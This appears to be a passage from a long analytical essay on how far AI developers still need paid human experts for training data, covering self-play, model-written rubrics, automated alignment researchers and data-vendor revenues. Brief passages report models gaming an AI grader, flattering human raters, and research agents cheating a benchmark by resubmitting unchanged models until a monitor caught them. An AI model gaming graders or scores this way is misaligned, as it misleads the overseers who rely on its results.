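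Models may already do some of the work in those 90 percent well, because Mercor left out tests that the best models have saturated. It also left out tests that consist only of questions or requests for advice, limited the number of tests for each group of occupations, and required each test to have at least 25 public tasks, except for its own APEX tests. Mercor acknowledges that any incomplete list of tests makes coverage look lower than it is.

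Models also learn plenty that nobody tests. A model may have been pretrained on thousands of court forms and clerks' letters without ever being tested on them. It may also fail at half of a clerk's work without anyone at an AI company noticing. Ten clerks could quickly estimate its failure rate, to within about seven percentage points, by each trying 20 of their usual tasks on it.

Mercor sells tests and training tasks, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the uncovered occupations, each of which could bring an order. For someone predicting how long experts will still have something to teach AI, the map is most useful as a list of occupations nobody has examined. Some will yield many useful questions, and in others the model will already be able to do the work.

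### Will people keep learning?

Experts can go on supplying new knowledge only if people keep becoming experts. The historian Margaret O'Mara warns that human expertise may shrink as people rely on AI. A tax lawyer could then run out of things to teach a model because she had stopped learning, even if the model hadn't improved.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe one way this could happen. In their model of a firm, a café manager who owns her café has a strong reason to study the neighbourhood's tastes, because she would keep some of the benefit even if she broke with headquarters. If AI lets headquarters hold both the café and the knowledge, she loses that fallback. She then has less reason to learn than before, unless central coordination multiplies the value of her effort by more than 1 + 3*α*, where *α* is the share of that value she could realise alone. If she could realise half of it,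 the multiplier must exceed 2.5.

A junior lawyer is in a somewhat similar position if a model will soon copy whatever she spends years mastering. Polanyi's apprentices learned by working beside a master. She may also get less practice, because beginners in many offices learn by doing the routine analysis that Foody wants people to do once and then leave to an agent. If too few beginners become experts, developers will have to pay more for the experts who remain, at a time when only good experts can still find the model's mistakes.

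None of this is a measured decline in expertise. But some contractors already use AI to write what developers buy as human knowledge. When a contractor has a chatbot write a rubric and sells it as her own, the developer pays an expert's rate for something it could have generated itself. Company archives will have the same problem as employees write more emails and reports with chatbots, which may make older archives more valuable.

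## Can models write and grade their own training material?

If a chatbot writes good enough rubrics, a developer can use it directly instead of hiring a contractor who submits the chatbot's rubrics as her own. Training needs tasks the model sometimes fails and a score for each attempt. Experts have supplied both, but software can now do parts of the work. Programs can check answers automatically, and models can grade replies against written principles, draft rubrics, or set their own tasks.

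### Answers that software can check

An expert needs to write a mathematics question and its answer only once, and software can then check any number of attempts against that answer. For code, the expert writes tests instead, usually a list of inputs with the outputs a correct program should give.

Automatic checks spare people the grading, but someone still has to find questions the model gets wrong, and it may now get even very hard ones right. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished, checkable research problems in theoretical physics, written by physicists. Each would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, which had also solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4, got 98 percent right at an average cost of under $3 per problem, so all but one were useless for teaching it.

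Checking only the final answer also rewards a model that reached it by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one remedy, adding criteria that penalise spurious steps. It also cites work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than either method alone.

A proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before. An expert supplies a precise statement of what to prove, and a person or a model writes the proof in a formal language. Nobody has to know the proof in advance, so the checker can score any attempt, even at an unsolved problem.

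AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for competition mathematics, learned this way. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that the system started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then produced about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

### Self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 without human examples. It was given only the rules of each game, began with random moves and played against itself. The rules determined who won, and training favoured the moves that led to wins. Within 24 hours it was beating the strongest existing programs. Its opponent was always as good as it was, so it never ran out of challenging games.

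A game supplies its own tasks and score, but language models have neither by default, so Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write small programming puzzles for itself. Suppose it writes a program that reverses a word and drops the last letter, and chooses "lemon" as the input. Python runs the program and gets "nome". The training software can then hide the output and ask the model to predict it, or hide the input and ask for a word that produces "nome". "Demon" would also be correct, so Python checks the model's answer by running the program on it. In another kind of puzzle, the model sees some inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

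The model also earns a reward for setting good puzzles. It tries each puzzle several times. If it always or never solves the puzzle, the reward is zero; otherwise, the reward is the share of attempts that failed. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875 and one solved seven times earns 0.125. A similar rule determines whether an expert's question is useful, but here the model searches for useful puzzles itself. As it improves, it has to write harder puzzles to earn the same reward.

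Zhao and colleagues used self-play to train a small coding model (7 billion parameters). It averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests, against 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. In coding it scored 61.6, barely ahead of its best rival's 61.3. In mathematics it improved from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. A model trained on 484,000 collected mathematics and coding problems scored 45.8 in mathematics, so collected problems still helped in the field they came from. Larger models gained more from self-play, which suggests that a frontier developer would see larger gains than these.

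The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. The reward also depends only on difficulty, so the model can earn it with programs that nobody would want. A more basic obstacle for most professions is that they have no equivalent of the Python interpreter to check automatically whether a piece of work, such as a letter of tax advice, is correct.

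### Grading by written principles

Where software can't check the work, a second model can judge it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, made this practical for judging whether answers are harmful. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The trained model then produces pairs of answers, and a second model picks the one that better follows a principle. Developers use those choices to train a preference model, which supplies the scores for reinforcement learning.

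Bai and colleagues wrote a short list of principles and used the model's choices in place of tens of thousands of human judgements about harm. They still used human ratings for helpfulness.

A principle gives the grader a criterion, but it can't supply a fact the grader lacks. A grading model given the principle "Prefer the letter that warns the client about deadlines" would choose the right letter to Anna, who stands to lose her tax break if she waits too long to sell. But if both letters omit the deadline and the grading model has no information about it, the principle doesn't help. The tax lawyer could stop choosing between letters that differ in tone or clarity, but would still have to catch what every model missed.

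A model trained against an AI grader may also learn to tailor its answers to the grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at going after what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression. Human raters have the same weakness, since models learned to flatter them. But a model in training can try far more answers on an AI grader, which gives it more chances to find the grader's blind spots.

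### Rubrics with and without experts

A rubric limits a grader's freedom by listing the points to check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model can write the rubric as well as an expert can. They work at Scale AI, so they have an interest in the answer.

In this method, a model reads a question and a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. A small model then answers the question 16 times, a grading model scores the answers with the rubric, and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO adjusts the small model towards those that scored higher.

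Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench for a direct comparison with experts because physicians had already written rubrics for its conversations. They trained the same small model in several ways on about 3,500 conversations, tested it on 1,000 others, and scored the test with the physicians' rubrics.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grades from 1 to 10, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
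| Grades from 1 to 10, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

When given a reference answer, the model wrote rubrics that worked about as well for training as the physicians' own. The model's 1.1-point lead means little, since a very similar configuration elsewhere in the study scored 37.2. But the physicians' rubrics didn't score higher, even though they should have had an advantage because the test used the same kind of rubric.

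Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial because rubrics written without a reference answer did worse, but their other results make this less clear. The rubrics in the table came from OpenAI's o3-mini. When GPT-4o wrote them without reference answers, the trained model scored 34.2 percent, within a point of its score with the physicians' rubrics. Using a better model to write the rubrics made up for about half of the loss from omitting reference answers.

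A frontier developer also has no stronger model to write rubrics for its best one. A model that doesn't know about Anna's deadline will leave it out of the rubric too. But in one comparison, a student model still reached 31.9 percent when a model of the same size wrote the rubrics without reference answers, far above the 23.9 percent for plain grades. The grader was a stronger model in both cases. Models can evidently list what a good answer should contain better than they can produce one, which researchers call the generation–verification gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) is a more recent attempt to use this gap in fields without checkable answers.

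These scores give a rough idea of how much experts can still add. Physicians' rubrics added 10.9 points to the result of plain grades, and model-written rubrics without reference answers added 8.1, about three quarters as much. If a developer can get those 8.1 points at almost no cost, the physicians' rubrics are worth only the remaining quarter. Dividing *V* by four in the formula for the closing date removes two halvings of the failure rate, which would shorten a 26-month window to 14 months if the failure rate halves every six months. When GPT-4o writes the rubrics, the physicians' advantage is only 0.6 points and the window would close almost at once, although a difference that small could easily be noise.

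Pitfalls seem to be the hardest criteria for a model to write. Removing them made no difference to the score, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model's pitfalls were too vague, since predicting common mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. A tax lawyer who has watched clients move back into a condominium for no reason knows to subtract points from an answer that recommends it. Newer work still uses experts. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) combines rubrics with feedback from subject-matter experts to train agents.

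The best result in the table came from combining a little human judgement with a lot of model judgement. A reference answer supplies information the model may lack, and the model does the tedious work of splitting that answer into criteria.

### Proofs that no expert could supply

Mathematics is the field where models depend least on experts for answers. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions the November announcement of a Lean proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that dates from 1859. No vendor could have commissioned answers to such problems, because no expert had them. A proof that Lean accepts can also go into the next model's training data without anyone grading it. But Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means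 what mathematicians intended, so someone who understands the subject still has to read at least the statement.

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary prose, and judging them still takes a lot of expert time. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. The problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and Astra alone solved seven in a run that cost $36.

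Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the solutions. Five systems and ten problems make at most 50 solutions, so if the experts worked both days in full, each solution took more than a day of expert time to grade. At the $100 an hour used in the earlier examples, grading would have cost nearly $1,000 per solution, while Astra produced its solutions for less than $4 each.

The experts assessed citations and exposition as well as correctness. They judged only four of Astra's ten solutions to have adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition. Developers could train models to do better on both, but they would need someone's judgement about what makes a proof clear and whose earlier work should be cited.

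### Research with a score

In AI research, a method can raise a test score without being useful. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose a part of the field with unusually good measures. They had AI agents work on ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Public benchmarks already measured each fault.

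Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on a fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, saw the score and tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers, so most methods trained the small model on selected examples of its own output.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents could revise their methods after seeing scores, but the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it was partly luck.

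In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The runs with human ideas did no better, so those ideas would have been a poor purchase for a developer. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, while a single idea could cost $1,200.

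The agents may also reduce the need for ordinary human data. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training examples for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had produced a set of roughly 2,400 examples that brought the early version's score in an automated safety audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent. Meta had used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023. But the early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten faults, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of its safety training.

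People chose the faults, selected and tested the benchmarks, and held one benchmark back to check whether the improvements were real. This work mattered because agents that trained against a single benchmark found methods that didn't generalise. People will have to repeat it as models improve and the existing benchmarks become too easy. A monitoring model also caught 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 methods, most of which involved resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

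### Research without a score

How well models choose what to work on is harder to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

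The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 55 of the 92 pairs, or 60 percent. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77 percent. Random guessing would match the researchers on 55 or more pairs about one time in 25. Since the team tested many models, one could score this well by luck, so even the best may have had no real skill at the task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models of the time on other tests, scored near chance.

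The researchers' own judgements needed discussion and filtering before they were usable. At first, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident scores raised agreement to 68 percent, and dropping the close calls raised it to 77 percent. A developer who wanted to train a model on such preferences would have to pay several researchers to judge each pair and then discard many of the results.

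*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published two months later, seems to contradict *TASTE*. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

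The study measured skill by computing time. If an expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach some score and a model needs 20, the model gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. For the best models, this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

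The two tests measure different parts of research. *TasteVal* gives the model a problem, and each experiment returns a number, so the model can find out that an idea was bad and try another. In *TASTE* the model has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. Nobody knows whether the proposals researchers preferred would have worked better, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could in principle be right. But scores near 50 percent look more like guessing than a different opinion.

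Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score in four of the problems, telling models only that a hidden measure existed and giving them no way to test their work against it. Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06, though with only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The models built substitute tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often assembled its tests from public datasets. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. So models can partly make up for a missing measure, and newer models seem to do this better.

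Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the human ones. But the experts were better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment.

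Studies of other research found a similar pattern. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short on concrete approaches. The test penalises good ideas that nobody pursued, so it measures how well models predict researchers' work more than how well they could replace researchers.

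### Learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect models to outgrow expert judgement altogether. They argue that AI is moving from an era of human data to one in which agents learn mostly from their own experience. They write that the knowledge extracted from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

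Silver and Sutton argue that copying people can make a model about as good as they are, but won't lead it to discoveries, which lie beyond what people know. They also argue that human grading limits a model, because an expert who rates a plan before anyone tries it can reward only ideas she recognises as good. They want the reward to come from what happens when the plan is tried. For example, a fitness assistant could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and steps instead of a trainer's opinion of its advice.

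They still leave some role for people. A user might occasionally say how satisfied she is, and the system would adjust which measurements it tries to improve, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a great deal of learning.

Silver has since repeated the argument in a talk that Physics World reported, comparing such a system to a baby exploring its world. He has also left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Scale AI, which like Silver has a financial stake in how the shift turns out, replied that it sees both opportunities and challenges in it.

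But much expert work has no quick or reliable outcome to learn from. If Anna follows bad advice, she may not find out until she files a tax return years later, and a good outcome may only mean that nobody checked. Suppose one style of letter leads to trouble for 1 percent of clients and another for 2 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 2,300 clients for each style to tell them apart, and would have to wait years for the results. The lawyer's rubric gives a score in minutes because she has already seen, or heard about, how such cases turn out.

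Measurements can also mislead. An assistant rewarded for more steps and a lower heart rate might push a user with a bad knee to walk too much. Someone has to notice the problem and change the reward, and in medicine or law, noticing it would take an expert.

Models' own experience should replace expert teaching soonest where results come quickly and often, as in code, mathematics and some laboratory work. Elsewhere, a simulated workplace can produce results faster, but someone has to decide what the simulation rewards.

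### What is left for the expert

| Substitute | Expert work it can replace | Expert work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Grading attempts and, with a proof checker, writing solutions | Choosing and stating problems, writing tests |
| Self-play | Writing practice tasks | Deciding which skills matter, building a reliable score |
| Written principles | Routine choices between two replies | Writing the principles, catching facts the grader lacks |
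| Model-written rubrics | Drafting most criteria | Reference answers, common mistakes |
| Automated researchers | Proposing and testing methods | Choosing questions, designing benchmarks |
| Experience | Feedback where results come quickly | Judging work whose results come late or never |

Developers can reuse much of the remaining expert work. They can use one set of benchmarks to guide hundreds of experiments and one list of principles to decide thousands of comparisons, so they may need fewer hours from experts even where they still need them.

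Our tax lawyer could write Anna a good letter, have a model turn it into a rubric, and add whatever the model left out. If that takes her one hour instead of the ten that a full rubric can take, a developer could cover the same questions with a tenth of her time, or ten times as many questions in the same time as before. Demand for her work depends on which the developer chooses.

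## Is demand for expert input falling?

So far, developers have increased their purchases of human data. Vendors' revenues grew quickly through 2026, even as many of the people who produce the data lost projects or took lower pay. Both can happen because total spending depends on how many kinds of work developers buy and how long they keep buying each kind.

### What the vendors earn

Vendors usually quote annualised gross revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, before subtracting what they pay contractors. *Mercor*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts the company's annualised gross revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion at the end of October 2026.

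Annualised figures overstate what a fast-growing company has taken in over the past year. Financial documents obtained by The Information show that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. That implies about $360 million for 2025. At October's pace, Mercor would take in more than $614 million in a single quarter.

| Vendor | Earlier revenue | Later revenue | Measure |
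|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $760 million (end of 2025) | $3 billion (October 2026) | Annualised |
| Handshake | $550 million (January 2026) | Nearly $1 billion (a few months later) | Annualised |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion (2024) | $1.4 billion (2025) | Annualised, then full year |
| Scale AI | $870 million (2024) | Just under $1 billion (2025) | Full year |

The Handshake figures come from two people familiar with its finances, who spoke to The Information. Handshake started as a job site for college graduates, and a year earlier its AI training business brought in only $5 million to $10 million on the same measure. The Surge figures are less certain, since the first is an estimate from Sacra's *Surge AI* and the second comes from a short profile, *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026).

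Mercor and Handshake may have taken some of this business from Scale AI. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for $14 billion, and within days OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). But Scale's annual revenue has never reached $1 billion, and Mercor's annualised revenue rose by more than $2 billion between December 2025 and October 2026, so customers who left Scale can explain only part of the growth.

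Scale's own revenue didn't fall either, but it may no longer be a good measure of demand for human data. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that the new chief executive shifted investment from data labelling towards helping companies such as Ernst & Young build their own AI applications.

There is less information from the buyers' side. In a September 2025 policy paper, *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, Hovde (2025) put spending at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading AI developer. Six months later, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* that many developers were increasing their budgets for training environments tenfold that year and already spending over $1 billion each. Foody sells to these developers, so he has good information about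 their spending but also good reason to exaggerate it.

Chinese developers have become customers too. The six biggest together pay American data vendors about $500 million a year, according to a Forbes article summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The figure is third-hand, since Forbes got it from two data entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI at a conference in Seoul in August 2026, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

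Mercor's growth has slowed a little. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the company's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by June, so it grew about 2.6-fold in the first six months of the year and 1.5-fold in the next four. The doubling time rose from a little over four months to nearly seven. Growth is still very fast, and October's figure was already above the $2.8 billion that Mercor had told investors to expect by the end of the year.

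### How much of the money reaches experts

Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. At that share, it would have paid them about $3.7 million a day in June. If contractors still received the 60 to 70 percent that Sacra gives, Mercor paid them between $4.9 million and $5.8 million a day in October.

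These estimates follow earlier figures from Mercor itself. The company was paying out over $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, Slashdot's summary of a Bloomberg article. By January 2026 the figure was about $2 million, according to Mercor's website, as cited in Angelo (2026), *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*. The January figure looks a little high, because paying $2 million every day would have taken 96 percent of revenue at Sacra's estimated pace for the end of 2025. Perhaps Mercor counted only working days, or business picked up sharply in January.

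Experts' share of Mercor's revenue is shrinking, and the company expects it to shrink further. Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor forecasts 46 percent for 2027 and 56 percent for 2030. If nearly all the direct costs are contractors' pay, experts received about 73 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025 and would get about 44 cents in 2030. Between mid-2026 and 2027, revenue could grow by almost a quarter without any increase in experts' total pay.

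A vendor can increase its profit margin by selling the same work more than once. EconoTimes notes that vendors may adapt or reuse training environments, and that Forbes described standard datasets available to several buyers. If Tencent buys a set of finance tasks that an American developer has already paid for, the vendor earns more revenue but bankers do no additional work. So the $500 million from China could represent much less than $500 million of new work.

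### Hours, people and hourly pay

Mercor's average pay in January was $86 an hour. At that rate, $2 million a day buys about 23,000 hours of work, the equivalent of roughly 4,000 full-time workers. Sacra says Mercor has more than 30,000 contractors active each week. If both figures describe the same period, the average contractor worked between five and six hours a week. Angelo reports that some work 10 hours and others 40 or more, so a great many must work very little. The number of contractors therefore overstates how much expertise developers are buying.

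Total hours have almost certainly increased since then. Payments had more than doubled by October, so hours could have fallen only if average pay had risen above about $210 an hour. A year earlier, the highest rate Mercor advertised for contract work was $185 an hour.

Top advertised rates have gone up. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering $400 an hour to a civil rights attorney in October 2026. A year earlier, Surge AI had offered up to $1,000 an hour, but for startup chief executives and venture capital partners. Advertisements don't show how many people earn these rates or for how many hours.

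High pay can mean that a developer values a lawyer's questions more than it used to, or that it needs a better lawyer to find any mistakes. In the second case, the window gets shorter. In the earlier example with a 26-month window, half an hour of drafting cost $50. At $400 an hour, it would cost $200, and the window would close after about 14 months if the value of a useful question stayed the same.

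### Whose work has dried up

Generalists were the first to lose work. In July 2025 Scale AI cut 14 percent of its staff and dropped 500 of its thousands of contractors. Scale's chief executive told employees that the company had hired too many people too quickly and that "shifts in market demand" had also contributed, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*. That September Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 people, mostly general raters, and said it would expand its specialist team tenfold. In November Mercor ended a project that paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour, then offered many of them similar work at $16.

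These cuts fit what developers had learned about the limits of ratings. Knowing which of two chatbot replies people prefer gives a developer only "a crude signal", according to *Feeding the machine*. Surge AI's platform for this kind of work paid around $30 an hour, about a third of Mercor's average. Demand for general ratings hasn't disappeared, since OpenAI still had hundreds of contractors rating ChatGPT's replies in 2026, but the work has lost value compared with what specialists do.

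Specialists earn more, but their work doesn't necessarily last longer. Angelo says Mercor's projects run for weeks or months. A passage of Josh Dzieza's feature reprinted by Longreads describes a chemist who found jobs demonstrating poker and singing for AI. Dzieza expects the number of data workers to keep rising, but each job to last only until machines can imitate it.

The length of a job is a poor measure of the window, though, because many projects end for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Scale's contractors lost their work on OpenAI projects because Meta had bought a stake in Scale. Meta paused its work with Mercor after hackers attacked the company in March 2026, and that work had not resumed by July. A physician on one of those projects could have been finding mistakes every day until the project stopped.

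### More kinds of work, shorter windows

Spending can rise even as each window shortens. Suppose developers start buying two new kinds of expert work each month, such as tax advice and radiology reports, and spend $1 million a month on each kind until its window closes. Later they start buying five new kinds a month and spend $2 million a month on each, because the tasks are longer, but each window lasts half as long.

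| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of work started each month | 2 | 5 |
| Length of each window | 24 months | 12 months |
| Kinds under way at any time | 48 | 60 |
| Monthly spending on each kind | $1 million | $2 million |
| Total monthly spending | $48 million | $120 million |
| Kinds that end each month | 2 | 5 |

Total spending and the number of projects ending each month would both be two and a half times as high. More contractors would truthfully report that their work had run out, even though the industry was growing. A tax lawyer would find work for one year instead of two, and she might conclude that developers no longer needed experts just as they began to hire radiologists.

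Developers have been moving into new kinds of work in roughly this way. In April 2026 The Information reported rapid growth in the number of startups that label data or build training environments. One of them, Fleet, is a two-year-old company valued at $750 million that makes copies of business software for training models.

Some of the newest demand is for people who aren't experts. Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company, pays ordinary people to wear cameras while they cook, fold laundry and clean, then turns the footage into training data for robots. Its annualised revenue went from $1 million to $250 million in a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights* (2026), an interview with the company. This growth is not evidence of how long a lawyer's input will stay useful, though adding it to the revenue of Mercor and Surge AI gives a larger total for human data.

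The process can continue only while developers keep finding new kinds of work worth buying. The US Department of Labor's list, which Mercor used for its map of AI tests, has 923 occupations. Developers would need about 15 years to cover them all at five a month, or about a year and a half at 50 a month. Each occupation involves many tasks, so developers could return to the same one several times. They could also skip most occupations if practice in one helped with others.

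Total spending would give little warning that demand was about to end. In the later version of the example, it would stay at $120 million a month until developers stopped starting new kinds of work, then fall steadily to zero over the next 12 months as the remaining windows closed. A better indicator would be how long developers keep reordering the same kind of work, for example from chemists, and whether the repeat orders are shrinking. Vendors have this information but don't share it.

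### Does more computing require better tasks?

One argument is that spending on experts should keep rising because spending on computing does. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, has argued that cheap tasks waste expensive computing. A model practises each task many times, and the developer pays for every attempt even if the model learns nothing. The more a developer spends on attempts, the more it should be willing to pay for tasks the model can learn from.

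Let *T* be the price of a task, *K* the cost of the computing that a model uses to practise on it, and *q* the share of tasks that turn out to be sound. The cost of each sound task is then

(*T* + *K*)/*q*.

Suppose an expert charges $1,000 per task and 90 percent of the tasks are sound, while a cheap supplier charges $100 and only half are sound. If each task also uses $100 of computing, a sound task costs $1,222 from the expert and $400 from the cheap supplier. If each task uses $2,000 of computing, a sound task costs $3,333 from the expert and $4,200 from the cheap supplier. The expert becomes the better choice once computing costs more than about $1,000 a task.

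In this example, a developer should pay at most $180 plus 80 cents per dollar of computing for the expert's task. That is $1,780 when computing costs $2,000, and about $16,000 when it costs $20,000. The true maximum may be higher, since a task with a wrong answer key can teach the model something false as well as waste the computing.

So the argument works as long as cheap tasks remain much worse than expensive ones. A model that builds tasks could remove that difference. If its tasks cost $10 each and 80 percent of them are sound, the most a developer should pay the expert per task falls from $1,780 to about $260. If the model's tasks are as reliable as the expert's and as useful for training, the expert's tasks are worth only $10 each, however much the developer spends on computing.

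The argument also assumes that a bigger computing budget goes into more or harder tasks. But a developer can instead spend it on longer pretraining, or on more attempts at tasks it already owns. It can also reuse last year's environments for a new model, as long as that model still fails in them. In each case, computing grows without a matching increase in what experts earn.

Some evidence suggests that tasks written by specialists improve models. In September 2026 Mercor reported that its specialists had written 1,928 tasks for training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. After the training, the model completed 27.3 percent of a separate set of 480 tasks in a single attempt, up from 16.1 percent. If each training task took ten hours to write at $100 an hour, the full set cost about $1.9 million. SemiAnalysis, which doesn't sell such tasks, believes that environments from Surge AI played a major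 part in improving two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

But neither example includes a comparison with tasks that a model built. Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers provides a partial comparison, because a model produced about 2,400 training examples with good results. But the experiment dealt with well-measured faults such as flattery, which are easier to score than a lawyer's or banker's work. To test the argument properly, a developer would need to train the same model separately on expert-built and model-built tasks, with the same computing budget, in a field such as law.

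Mercor already relies heavily on models in its own business. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. He doesn't break down the model spending, and the salary figure excludes the much larger sum paid to contractors. If some of the model spending goes toward drafting or checking tasks, models may be taking over some of the work behind what customers think of as human data.

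### A few large customers

Companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, provided roughly $559 million of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about 91 percent. All other customers provided $55 million. If the model builders had spent half as much, the others would have had to spend about six times as much to make up for it. Similarly, Sacra attributes Surge AI's growth mainly to about a dozen developers.

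Palazzolo writes that AI developers have cut their spending on data vendors from time to time, and that the vendors are important to them but not "absolutely crucial". In one year, Scale AI missed both its revenue and profit targets. Some vendors responded by looking for buyers elsewhere, and Appen, an older Australian company, turned to Chinese model builders. That revenue could disappear for political reasons. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the US government should use existing law to stop American vendors from selling to Chinese developers.

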